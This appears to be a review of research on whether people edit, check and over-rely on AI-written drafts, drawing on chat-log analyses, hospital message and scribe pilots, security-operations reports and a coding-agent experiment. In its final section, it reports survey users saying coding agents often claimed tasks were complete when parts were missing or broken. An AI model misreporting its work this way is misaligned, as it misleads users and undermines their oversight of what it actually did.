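# Fast AI Drafts, User Revision and Over-Reliance

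## What does it mean to revise less, and when is accepting a draft over-reliance?

A generative AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that writes text or computer code in response to a typed request (a prompt). It can usually write a whole report, essay or customer reply within seconds. An AI draft is a complete or near-complete piece of work that the assistant produces for a person to use or change. Researchers have been asking whether people who start from such drafts revise, check and think less than people who write their own, and whether that harms them.

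Suppose the manager of a housing charity needs a two-page report on last quarter's enquiries. She pastes her figures into an AI assistant, gets a draft in ten seconds and sends it to her trustees unchanged. She may have read it closely, checked every figure and found nothing to fix, or she may have only glanced at the headings. The draft and the copy she sent are identical in both cases, so comparing them won't show which she did.

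### Revision, re-prompting and checking

People often advise users to "iterate" with an assistant, which can mean at least three things. Revision means changing the work, by hand or by choosing among suggested changes. Re-prompting means asking the assistant for another version. Checking means testing whether the draft is correct and complete. The manager checks without revising if she adds up the enquiries and finds that the total is right. She re-prompts without checking if she asks three times for a warmer tone and never looks at the numbers. She revises without checking if she polishes a sentence that has the wrong number in it.

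Refining a request and checking the result don't always go together in practice. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), a study by the company that makes Claude, covered 9,830 multi-turn conversations from one week in January 2026. About 12% of them produced an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. In those conversations, users refined their request over several turns more often than in the rest, by 9.7 percentage points, but were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (3.7) or ask the model to explain its reasoning (3.1). The figures are correlations, and Anthropic could observe only what people typed into the chat, so it would miss a programmer checking code by running it elsewhere. Re-prompting can't replace checking, but it isn't a bad sign in general. Across the whole sample, conversations with refinement were 5.6 times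 as likely as the others to include a challenge to the model's reasoning.

Re-prompting is a poor proxy for revision too. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) asked 200 people to write short stories and gave half of them an AI assistant. The writers whose stories contained the least AI text sent just under three prompts each, compared with an average of 3.57 for everyone with the assistant. They were more likely than the others to ask for a full draft, but then went back to the assistant far less often. Judged by prompts alone, they would appear to have put in less work.

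### Why revision might matter for thought

Much of the worry about people revising less rests on the idea that writing is a form of thinking. Thomson (2026), in *the process of writing*, traces that idea in part to a 1981 paper by Linda Flower and John Hayes, which described three basic writing processes: planning, translating (putting ideas into words, or drafting) and reviewing. Any of them can interrupt any other, so a writer may plan in the middle of a sentence or revise a thought before writing it down.

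On this account, a person who receives finished text skips some of the thinking involved in writing it. If the manager had written "enquiries rose because of the rent increase" herself, she might have stopped at "because" and noticed that she had no evidence that the increase was the cause. When the sentence is already in the draft, she has to question it deliberately.

The theory gives a reason to expect that less revision means less thought, but no estimate of how much less. Flower and Hayes were describing people who compose their own text, and somebody who reads an AI draft sceptically is also reviewing. Hayes has since changed the model in *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, adding working memory, motivation and transcription (getting the words onto the page) and no longer treating planning and reviewing as separate processes.

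### Stopping at good enough

Herbert Simon called taking the first acceptable option "satisficing". As Simon (1978) describes it in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, a person decides how good an option ought to be, searches, and stops at the first one that reaches that level. In the rival theory, people weigh the time and effort of each further search against its likely gain, which requires knowledge they seldom have. Satisficing is a way to choose with limited time and incomplete information, so it is not the same as laziness.

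An AI draft gives the manager an option with almost no search. If the draft meets her standard, she stops, and for a routine report that may be exactly right. But she has to judge whether it meets that standard, and a draft with a wrong total will seem to if she never checks the total.

Simon also held that people adjust their aspirations with experience, raising them when good alternatives are plentiful and lowering them when they are scarce. Somebody who can get five decent drafts in a minute might therefore become fussier, which weakens the simplest version of the worry that fast drafts make people hasty. The theory alone isn't enough to predict which effect would be stronger.

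### Over-reliance and appropriate reliance

Over-reliance means accepting AI output that the person should have rejected or corrected. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a behaviour, distinct from trust. A programmer who distrusts an assistant but pastes in its insecure code to meet a deadline is still over-relying on it. The paper's definition also includes handing over a task that the person should have done themselves.

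Appropriate reliance means accepting sound output and rejecting flawed output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, adopts a definition based on people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Rejecting sound advice is also a failure, called under-reliance.

Suppose an assistant offers ten suggestions for improving a report, seven sound and three flawed. Ann accepts all ten. Ben accepts six sound suggestions and one flawed one. Cara accepts four sound suggestions and all three flawed ones.

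| User | All suggestions accepted | Sound ones accepted | Flawed ones accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 of 10 (100%) | 7 of 7 (100%) | 3 of 3 (100%) | 7 of 10 |
| Ben | 7 of 10 (70%) | 6 of 7 (86%) | 1 of 3 (33%) | 8 of 10 |
| Cara | 7 of 10 (70%) | 4 of 7 (57%) | 3 of 3 (100%) | 4 of 10 |

Ann over-relies three times. Ben over-relies once and under-relies once. Ben and Cara have the same overall acceptance rate, and yet Ben can mostly tell good suggestions from bad while Cara does worse than chance. (Counting right decisions treats all mistakes as equal, which they aren't. If Ben's one flawed suggestion doubles the budget, he may have done more damage than someone who let two typing errors through.)

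If all ten suggestions had been sound, Ann would have made no mistake by accepting them all, whether she studied each one or clicked through without reading. Some suggestions must be flawed for her choices to show whether she checked them. People may accept flawed suggestions because they monitor a system less closely when it usually works (automation complacency) or because they follow its output instead of looking for evidence themselves (automation bias).

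Some experiments use a stricter test. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out a scheme in which a person answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice and may then switch. Over-reliance means abandoning a right answer for wrong advice. This separates people who follow the AI from people who already agreed with it, which a plain agreement rate cannot do. The test does not transfer well to drafts, because somebody who starts from a complete draft has no first answer to abandon. Ibrahim and colleagues add that a long output can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, and that career advice has no answer key. For such cases, they propose defining over-reliance as relying on the assistant and not getting the result one wanted. That definition seems too broad, since it would also include a careful user whose plan failed through bad luck.

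For the same reasons, a low editing rate proves nothing by itself. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examined a university's security operations center, where analysts decide whether network alerts are real attacks. It compared an assistant's draft reports on 108 alerts with the reports the analysts filed. In 34 cases, the analyst deleted the action the assistant had recommended and filed a report recommending none. Although this was arguably the most consequential part of the draft, the median similarity between draft and final report in those cases was still 94.2%, compared with 97.2% where the recommendation stayed. The study doesn't show whether the analysts were right to overrule the assistant, because no independent analysts reworked the alerts.

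Welzel and Vincent (2026) make a sensible distinction in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*. They call the overlap between AI text and a person's text "adoption" and reserve "over-reliance" for cases of demonstrated harm.

### How researchers measure it

Five measures recur in this research.

| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Draft reuse | surviving part of the AI draft ÷ whole AI draft | A person keeps 200 words of a 400-word draft: 50%. |
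| Adoption | AI-attributable word sequences in the final text ÷ all word sequences in it | The same person adds 600 words of their own, so about 25% of the final text came from the AI. |
| ROUGE-1 (recall form) | single words shared with a reference text ÷ words in the reference text | "The server was updated" shares three of the four words in "the server was attacked": 75%. |
| Prompt count | number of requests to the assistant | A person asks for a draft and then for a shorter one: two. |
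| Acceptance of planted errors | planted errors left in the final work ÷ planted errors | A researcher puts four false figures in a draft and three survive: 75%. |

Draft reuse and adoption have different denominators, and they can differ widely for the same person, as the example in the table shows. Researchers often estimate draft reuse with a similarity score. Banstola and colleagues remove formatting and compare the words in the AI draft and the analyst's report, ignoring their order, so a draft that was only rearranged would appear unchanged. Reports that analysts wrote from scratch still scored about 50%, because both texts name the same addresses, machines and alerts. A score of 50% therefore means that roughly none of the draft survived.

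For adoption, Jo and Raghavan cut the final text into overlapping sequences of a fixed number of words and look for each sequence in the assistant's replies. If it appears there, they find the earliest reply that contains it and look at the prompt that produced that reply. A sequence that was already in the prompt belongs to the user; otherwise it counts as the AI's:

adoption = AI-attributable sequences ÷ all sequences

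When adoption is measured with ten-word sequences, a single edit lowers it more in a short text than in a long one. A 250-word story contains 241 such sequences. If the writer copies the whole story from the assistant and changes one word in the middle, ten sequences no longer match, and adoption falls from 100% to 96%. In a 100-word text, the same change affects ten of 91 sequences, and adoption falls to 89%. Jo and Raghavan therefore used three-word sequences in a second experiment, where the texts were product pitches of 100 to 125 words.

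Adoption also tracks wording more closely than ideas. If the manager tells the assistant exactly what is wrong with a paragraph and it rewrites the paragraph, the new wording mostly counts as the AI's. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) uses a related measure, based on the suggestions that writers accept, and warns that this measure undercounts the AI's ideas when people paraphrase or retype them.

Word-overlap scores need a baseline. *From Detection to Response* (2026), for instance, uses ROUGE-1, a common overlap score, to compare AI-written security reports with expert ones. Welzel and Vincent used a related score, Jaccard, which divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Their 47 participants wrote about a short story by O. Henry, sometimes with an AI suggestion in view and sometimes without. Their answers' overlap with the suggestion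 was 0.108 when they could see it and 0.093 when they couldn't. Most of the overlap therefore came from writing about the same story, but a reader who saw only the 0.108 would have credited all of it to the AI.

Prompt counts are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because "make it better" and a page of detailed corrections each count as one prompt. They also vary widely between people. In Jo and Raghavan's story experiment, the standard deviation, 3.23, was nearly as large as the mean.

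Planted errors are the most direct test of over-reliance among the five, because the researcher knows in advance which parts of the draft a person should reject. But someone has to choose the errors, and they may be easier or harder to spot than the mistakes assistants really make.

### Three claims

People who complain about fast AI drafts often combine three claims: that users edit the drafts little, that the speed of the answer is the cause, and that users are worse off as a result. Any one of these could be true while the others are false.

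Records of how often people reuse and adopt drafts give some evidence of how much they edit. An experiment can show that speed reduces editing only if it varies the wait and keeps the draft the same, because fast answers also tend to be long, fluent and complete, and any of those qualities could discourage editing. To show that editing less is harmful, researchers need separate evidence that errors reached the finished work or that people became less capable once they no longer had the assistant.

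## How much of an AI draft do people change before they use it?

How much people change AI drafts varies widely between workplaces. In one set of records, people submitted 94% of the AI's drafts unchanged, while in another they made no changes to only about 1% of the drafts they used. The difference is partly due to the work itself, particularly whether the assistant had the facts the draft needed, and partly due to what the researchers chose to count.

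### Drafts taken whole or thrown away

In a classroom exercise described in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 students on one university course to audit an AI shopping assistant by trying to provoke unsafe or misleading answers and reporting what went wrong. Each student had 12 minutes without help and 12 minutes with a set of AI tools. One tool flagged possible failures in the conversation, and another drafted the report, usually in three or four sentences. The students submitted 160 reports with the drafting tool available, and 150 of them (94%) were exactly as the AI had written them. The median report was 52 words long, compared with 16 when students wrote their own.

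The 94% figure should not be treated as a general rate. Most of the students had never done this kind of work, and little depended on the reports. They were also told to find as many failures as possible in 12 minutes, so polishing a report left less time for the search. A 52-word draft may also have been better than the 16 words students otherwise wrote. Still, one student said of working with the AI that they "didn't spend much time actually thinking about it", and students seem to have passed on some bad judgements. The flagging tool reported a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, and in 264 of those the student recorded the same type of failure. Park and colleagues counted only 51 of the 310 prompts as successful attacks. Part of that gap may come from their definition, which required an attack to produce the particular failure it was aimed at. But some students complained that the tool flagged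 harmless replies, and the records suggest that students seldom overruled it.

Banstola and colleagues studied security analysts who were doing their real jobs and signed the reports they filed. For each alert, an AI assistant looked up the addresses and machines involved and drafted a closing report. Across 108 alerts between April and July 2026, median draft reuse was 96.7% and the mean was 85.5%. The mean is much lower because, while reuse was 90% or higher in 69 cases, a smaller group had reuse of around 50%. Analysts filed 35 drafts verbatim, except for at most a caption or a stray opening line, and wrote 10 reports from scratch.

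On this measure, a score of about 50% means a full rewrite, and the 10 reports that analysts wrote from scratch had a median score of 51.3%. If 50% means that none of the draft survived and 100% means that all of it did, the mean score of 85.5% means that about 71% of the draft survived. This estimate is rough, because some of the reports written from scratch scored above 70%.

Banstola and colleagues describe the analysts' choice as nearly binary, either taking the draft or writing their own. That seems mostly right, although 21 of the 108 reports scored between 75% and 95%. Even among the 63 drafts that analysts used in part, the most common edit, in 20 cases, was to cut or change the recommended action and leave nearly everything else alone.

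The analysts' decisions give some indication of whether they read what they signed, which the similarity scores can't show. They kept at least some of the assistant's text in 91% of cases but its verdict (benign, uncertain or malicious) in only 67%. Of the 40 alerts that the assistant called uncertain, they closed 26 as benign. Fifteen of those 26 involved the same pattern, a web address typical of a "tunnel", which lets people reach a program on a private computer from the internet. Such an alert looks odd in isolation but is ordinary on a university network, where students run their own machines. The analysts knew this, but the assistant did not. The researchers identified one invented detail, a web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. An analyst caught it by asking the assistant where it had come from.

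Analysts also did some of their revising in advance, since they could rewrite the assistant's standing instructions, including the order of the investigation and the layout of the report. Median reuse was 98.2% on the 55 alerts where an analyst had written the instructions, compared with 69.8% on the 38 that ran under the original default. Analysts chose which instructions to use, and the assistant changed in other ways over the same months, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions. But an analyst who has already told the assistant how they like a report has less to fix in the draft, and comparing the draft with the final text doesn't measure that earlier work. Analysts also rarely made up for light editing by re-prompting the assistant. In 91 of the 108 cases, they sent no meaningful follow-up message.

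### Replies to patients

Early hospital pilots look like the opposite case, because clinicians used few of the AI drafts. When a patient writes to the clinic through an online portal, the medical records system drafts a reply, and the doctor or nurse can start from the draft or from a blank page. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists live pilots in which clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. A later and broader review, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), also found low uptake, and found that clinicians almost always needed to edit the drafts before sending them.

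The 17.5% comes from Afshar, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers*, who followed 27 physicians at UW Health in Wisconsin for eight months of 2023. GPT-4 wrote 7,605 drafts and the physicians used 1,327. They left 202 identical or nearly identical, which Afshar and colleagues report as 2.6% of all drafts. That percentage overstates how much the physicians edited, because most of the drafts it counts were never used. The 202 are about 15% of the drafts they did use. Another 502 (38%) stayed broadly similar. The physicians changed the remaining 620 or so, just under half, enough that the researchers classed the result as different.

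These doctors ignored most drafts and heavily reworked many of those they did use. The low uptake may have been partly due to who was using the system. When 17 nurses joined the trial and the group received some extra training, the share of drafts used rose to 35.8%.

A Dutch study seems at first to contradict all this. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, followed 100 clinicians at an academic hospital for 16 weeks in 2024. Clinicians chose the draft for 58% of replies, and those who made real use of it kept about 86% of its words. A hurried reader could conclude that most replies were mostly the AI's work, which is not what happened:

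| Replies | Number | Share of all replies |
|---|---|---|
| All replies sent | 919 | 100% |
| Started from a blank page | 390 | 42% |
| Started from the AI draft | 529 | 58% |
| Started from the draft, with less than a 10% match to it | 302 | 33% |
| Started from the draft, with at least a 10% match | 227 | 25% |

The 86% is the median for the 227 replies in the last row, a quarter of the replies, which the researchers selected because they overlapped with the draft. The researchers used a cut-off because a clinician might click on the draft by accident and then delete it. But 302 of the 529 replies in which a clinician clicked on the draft fell below the cut-off, which seems too many to explain by accidents alone. It's also unclear how much of the draft those 302 replies kept. Their median match was 1% on BLEU-1, the word-overlap score used for the cut-off, but 58% on ROUGE-1, the score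 behind the 86%. Replies that started from a blank page scored only 16% on ROUGE-1, so the clinicians in the 302 cases may have kept more of the draft than the label suggests.

For the 227 replies begun from an AI draft, the median time spent writing was 74 seconds, compared with 88 for replies begun from a blank page. But clinicians took 53 seconds to start writing instead of 34, since they had a draft to read as well as the patient's message. The total was 153 seconds with the draft and 157 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) found similar results among 122 physicians at UC San Diego Health. Access to drafts was associated with a 21.8% increase in reading time and replies that were 17.9% longer, with no detectable change in the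 time spent replying. The extra reading may have been careful checking or just more text on the screen, but the physicians did not save time by approving drafts at a glance.

Tai-Seale and colleagues also print some AI drafts beside the replies that physicians sent. In two of these, the physician kept the pleasantries but changed the medical content. One draft answered a patient with elbow pain by raising the possibility of an X-ray or physical therapy. The physician kept the opening line about being glad that the patient's knee was better, then explained that an X-ray was unlikely to show much and asked the patient to come in for an examination first. In the other, the physician kept the good wishes about a holiday weekend and a trip to Thailand but reworked the passages about a prescription and blood tests.

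That division of labour was partly deliberate. To comply with European rules on medical devices, the Dutch hospital had instructed its model not to give medical advice, which many patients presumably wanted. All specialties used the same instructions, yet the share of replies begun from a draft ranged from 21% in oncology to 100% in orthopedics. These pilots also date from 2023 and 2024 and mostly used GPT-4, which is far behind current models. Their low uptake is therefore weak evidence about what clinicians would do with a good draft today.

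### When a small edit changes the meaning

AI "scribes" give clinicians a better starting point because they draft the visit note from the conversation at the appointment. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on 31 physicians who tried one at the University of California, Davis, in the summer of 2024. The physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 143 of 960 notes (15%) unchanged. The trial produced 7,545 notes, but the vendor could supply note-by-note editing data for only those 960. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% of words changed to 69.3%, so the median is a poor guide to what any particular doctor does.

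The physicians also rated 356 drafts for errors and had no concerns about 242 of them (68%), yet they edited 85% of notes. The two samples differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that physicians changed many notes that had little wrong with them. However, 19 of the 356 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that could have seriously harmed a patient if nobody had corrected it. Taylor and colleagues don't report whether any of the 143 unedited notes contained such an error.

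Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 713 edited passages in 200 such notes from another Californian hospital system and found that most of the edits weren't about style. Forty percent of the passages had a change to a test, procedure or order, 30% to a symptom and 27% to a medication. Only 7% had a change to tone or how certain the note sounded. The study included only notes that clinicians had edited, so it can't show how often they edit.

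It also shows that counting changed words can miss important edits. In one example, the draft gave the dose of an epilepsy drug as "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician changed it to 500 mg. In a long note, that edit would change only a fraction of a percent of the words. The security analysts made a similar edit when they cut the recommended action from the end of a report.

### Drafts beside the page

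In all these workplaces, people could put the AI's text straight into the document they were about to file. Welzel and Vincent tested a weaker kind of exposure, in which the AI suggestion appeared in a separate panel from the answer people were typing. Nearly all of the small rise in overlap they found came from an analytical task in which the suggestion was a complete answer. In that task, the overlap score was 0.128 for people who saw the suggestion and 0.104 for people who didn't. In a creative task, where the suggestion was a set of bullet points, the scores were 0.087 and 0.082, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with so few participants.

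Even so, 37 of the 47 participants said they had used the suggestion. More of them described taking a direction from it (22) than its wording (10), and a measure based on shared words will miss most of that influence. Having the suggestion didn't save time, either. On the analytical task, people with it took about 18 minutes and people without it about 15, though that difference could also be due to chance.

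Excluding people who used outside AI tools probably lowered the overlap that Welzel and Vincent measured. They had to exclude seven of their 54 participants for this reason, because they couldn't compare those participants' answers with AI text they had never seen. But people who paste from ChatGPT when told not to are presumably among the most likely to copy a suggestion, so the 47 who remained may have been unusually independent.

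### Compared with what?

The share of drafts that people left unchanged looks like the simplest figure to compare across studies:

| Study | Drafts counted | Left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 160 audit reports, with drafts available | 150 (94%) |
| Banstola and colleagues | 108 alerts that analysts chose to give the assistant | 35 (32%) |
| Taylor and colleagues | 960 visit notes with editing data | 143 (15%) |
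| Afshar and colleagues | 1,327 patient-message drafts that physicians used | 18 (1%) |

The 1% in the last row depends on a strict definition. Afshar and colleagues counted a draft as identical only if it matched almost to the character. Including the drafts they called "nearly identical" raises the figure to 15%, the same as for the visit notes.

These figures also lack a baseline, which is a larger problem. We can't tell whether people revise AI drafts unusually little without knowing how much the same people revise their own. When the manager of the housing charity writes a report herself, she changes her mind in the middle of sentences, deletes a paragraph and moves another. By the time she has a first draft, she has already done much of the revision, and she might well send it with two words changed. Comparing that draft with the final version would make her look as passive as somebody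 who forwards the AI's text. A fair test would record her keystrokes or the document's version history from the first word, with and without an AI draft.

The study closest to a baseline comes from New York University's hospitals. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) took 100 hospital stays and gave 10 junior doctors two summaries of each, one by the patient's physicians and one by an AI, without telling them which was which. The junior doctors had 10 minutes with the patient's records and three minutes to improve each summary. On average, they edited 31.5% of the AI's text and 44.8% of the physicians'.

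People edited the AI drafts less, but deference to the AI can't easily explain this, since they didn't know which summaries were the AI's. The likelier reason is that the AI drafts needed less work. Senior doctors who later compared the edited versions, also without knowing the source, found the AI-based ones more complete but slightly less accurate. When judging which version had fewer invented or mistaken details, they preferred the physician-based one in 52 of 200 comparisons and the AI-based one in 19, and rated the rest even. Lighter editing seems to have let a few more errors through, most of them minor.

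The junior doctors were editing other people's summaries, so this isn't a comparison with one's own first draft either. But doctors who are asked to improve an AI draft and given a standard to aim for can change nearly a third of it in three minutes. So when people change almost nothing, it's probably not because they can't edit quickly. They may have thought the draft was fine, or that improving it wasn't worth their time.

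Reuse figures also depend on whether discarded drafts are counted. Suppose ten colleagues each receive an AI draft. Six delete it and write their own, and the other four keep 95% of it. Average reuse is 95% among the used drafts but 38% across all ten. The Dutch figure of 86% covers only used drafts. Afshar and colleagues' figure of 2.6% has the opposite problem, because it groups drafts that physicians never used with drafts they rewrote.

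The security analysts chose which alerts to give the assistant, and they may have kept the awkward ones for themselves. Three of them supplied 100 of the 108 cases. Over the last four weeks of the study, about 48% of the centre's alerts went through the assistant, so more than half were still not counted. If everyone used the assistant for every alert, there would be less selection, but also fewer reports written without it to use as a baseline. One of the three heaviest users already worked this way, telling the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

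## Do people check output less when it looks finished?

Chat logs, surveys and experiments give more direct evidence of checking than editing records do. Overall, they suggest that people question a finished-looking document or program somewhat less than they question other answers. But most people do check in some way, and the experiments suggest that a bigger problem is that people check but miss the flaw.

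### More requests, fewer questions

Anthropic's AI Fluency Index starts from a list of 24 behaviours that its designers associate with using AI well, only 11 of which are visible in a chat. A Claude model judged whether each of the 11 was present in each of the 9,830 conversations in the sample. In 85.7% of the conversations, the user refined the work over several exchanges instead of accepting the first response. These conversations contained an average of 2.67 other behaviours from the list, compared with 1.33 in the rest.

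In the 1,209 conversations that produced an artifact, such as a document or a program, users gave more instructions but checked less than in the other 8,621:

| What users did | Difference when there was an artifact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarified their goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Provided examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several turns | +9.7 |
| Asked the model to explain its reasoning | −3.1 |
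| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 |

Artifact conversations were more likely to include refinement but less likely to include checking, even though the two went together in the sample as a whole. Conversations with refinement were four times as likely as those without it to include a remark about missing context. Based on the published figures, about 94% of artifact conversations included refinement, compared with about 85% of the others.

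Anthropic sampled only conversations with several exchanges, so the sample misses most people who took the first answer and left. The 85.7% therefore probably overstates how many users refine their work. The selection could also inflate the 9.7-point difference. People who are happy with a first draft have no reason to write again, so the artifact conversations in the sample may be mainly those where the first version needed changes. People in an ordinary chat may continue just because they have another question.

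Anthropic offers three possible explanations for the drop in checking. Users may treat work that looks finished as if it were finished. They may be doing tasks where accuracy matters less, such as designing a screen layout. Or they may be checking outside the chat. A fourth possibility is that users had less to point out. The largest drop was in how often they pointed out missing context, and Claude may have been missing less of it because users who asked for an artifact gave more goals, formats and examples at the start. The chat logs aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, and only the first supports the worry that people check less because output looks polished.

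A larger set of chats shows a similar difference between kinds of task. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used 489,283 pairs of an AI answer and the user's next message, from conversations that people shared publicly or agreed to donate between 2023 and 2025. In about 369,000 of these pairs, the user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for support for the answer or disputed it in 28.7% of those replies, and otherwise carried on.

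Conversations varied widely around this average. Biswas and Lin looked at those with at least five such replies and selected the 10% with the most questioning, in which users questioned at least 70% of the answers. This group included 14.0% of conversations that began with a request for technical help, 12.4% of those that began with a search for information and 5.2% of those that began with a writing task. People are most likely to receive a draft when they ask for help with writing, so this fits Anthropic's result. However, a cover letter also contains fewer claims to dispute than an answer about tax law, and Biswas and Lin did not adjust for such differences.

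Another of their findings counts against the idea that a confident, professional manner makes users less careful. Users were somewhat more likely to question answers that appealed to research, experts or some other authority than answers that didn't. Nearly 32% of the answers made such an appeal, while only 1.3% contained a web address. The link between appeals to authority and questioning is a correlation, and answers that cite authorities may concern more disputed subjects. The classification also relied on another AI model, although a human reviewer agreed with its label for about nine in ten of the replies it had marked as questioning the answer.

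### Polish in an experiment

To test whether a finished look reduces checking, researchers need to change a document's look but keep its content the same. Atlassian, a workplace software company, tried this with 903 people in office-type jobs. Each reviewed a colleague's proposal to reduce requests to the IT help desk by building a self-help website. The proposal had two serious flaws. It included no plan for getting employees to use the website, and it measured success by counting visits instead of help requests.

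One group read an unpolished version. A second group read a version that AI had polished by correcting the grammar, adding formatting and replacing plain words with business language. The third group read the polished version with the label "Status: Early Draft" and a request for feedback.

Readers of the polished version without the label were 22% less likely than readers of the unpolished one to notice the missing plan, and 15% less likely to notice the bad measure. These are relative reductions, so if 50% of readers of the unpolished version had noticed the missing plan, 39% of readers of the polished version would have. The polished version also made people 18% less willing to give feedback and 2.5 times as likely to rate the proposal as highly finalised.

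But these readers spent 62% more time on the review and read 31% more slowly, so they weren't skimming. This suggests that the polished version was longer and harder to read. The difficult prose may have hidden the flaws, and the finished look may have had little effect.

The label helps distinguish these explanations because it changed how finished the proposal seemed without changing its wording. With the label, the share of readers who considered the proposal highly finalised fell from 37% to 21%, and willingness to criticise returned to the level for the unpolished version. Atlassian's conclusion that the label almost entirely cancels the effect of polish seems too strong, because the request for feedback alone may have made people more willing to criticise. Atlassian also gives no figures on whether the label helped readers notice flaws, which is different from being willing to criticise.

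Atlassian also found that polish made little difference to how often managers and people aged 46 or over spotted the flaws, while people under 30 and entry-level staff did much worse with the polished version. Experience may well protect people, but a real effect is easier to miss in a small subgroup. The company has a commercial interest in how people share documents at work, so an independent repeat of the experiment would be useful.

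Polish might mislead readers partly because it used to take work. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), an opinion paper about AI-written science, describes rough drafts as a signal of how much effort lay behind the research, and polished writing as a sign that the author had at least thought about presentation. Atlassian's readers still seem to have inferred effort from polish, since they were 1.7 times as likely to agree that the author of the polished version had put in a lot of effort. The effect might be weaker on the person who requests a draft than on the colleague who receives it, because someone who has just watched an assistant write a report in ten seconds knows how little effort it took.

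### What people check, and what they miss

Most people who use AI say they check its answers. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, and 13% said they always did. The other 613 included many who didn't use AI, so the 75% doesn't describe the public as a whole. The figure is also self-reported, and people may overstate how often they check because checking sounds responsible.

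Respondents said they checked when the work was important, when they were responsible for it, or when AI had misled them before. They skipped checking when the task was trivial, when the tool had usually been right, or when checking would take up the time they had hoped to save. One said they were "using AI to be quick and that's an extra step". A quarter said they compared the answer with another source, usually through a search engine.

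About 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or absurd, or contradicted something they already knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that this rule fails when errors are hard to spot. It helps users catch a chatbot's nonsense but not one wrong total in a tidy report, and as assistants improve, more of their remaining mistakes will probably be hard to spot.

A laboratory study of programmers shows what can go wrong even when people check. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks and an AI agent that wrote the code. In two tasks, the code was correct. In two, it had a defect that made an automatic test fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect, meaning the code was wrong but passed the test. The researchers had told participants that the test covered only basic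 functions.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did some checking beyond the compulsory test in 65 of the 71 cases, but much of it could not have revealed the defect. In 23 cases, they only reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for.

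One task involved adding up a customer's charges and subtracting any refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily have exposed this. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance wasn't zero, but choosing that test required thinking about how the code might be wrong. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, although in five of those they failed to see what it meant.

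The programmers who succeeded took an average of 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 for those who missed the defect. This doesn't prove that more time would have helped the others, since finding a defect also creates work. The fix rate also rose with skill, from 17% of the silent defects for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

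A visible failure may have made participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a failed test, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, so this is weak evidence at best.

Dissanayake and colleagues had no group that wrote its own code, so they can't show that people check AI code less thoroughly than their own. They do show that the number of checks is a poor guide to whether a person would catch an error. The same caution applies to Anthropic's chat logs, where a user who only types "are you sure?" would probably count as questioning the model.

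### Approving an agent's actions

Besides writing code, coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code edit files, run commands and install software, and many ask for permission before each step. Users therefore have to check the agent's actions as well as its code. Even a careful reading of the finished code may not reveal that the agent deleted data or read a password.

People who carefully review a coding agent's code don't necessarily check its actions as carefully. For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. So did 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of respondents who often approved an action without close review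 was highest for using the internet or connected tools (36%) and lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%).

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make people review agents' actions more closely. Of the respondents who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may hear about more problems and also face more approval requests.

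About half of the same respondents (51%) had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible, and 41% said their agents often claimed to have completed a task when parts were missing or broken. A larger share (69%) agreed that reading line by line could not keep up with the amount of code, so appearance is only part of the difficulty.

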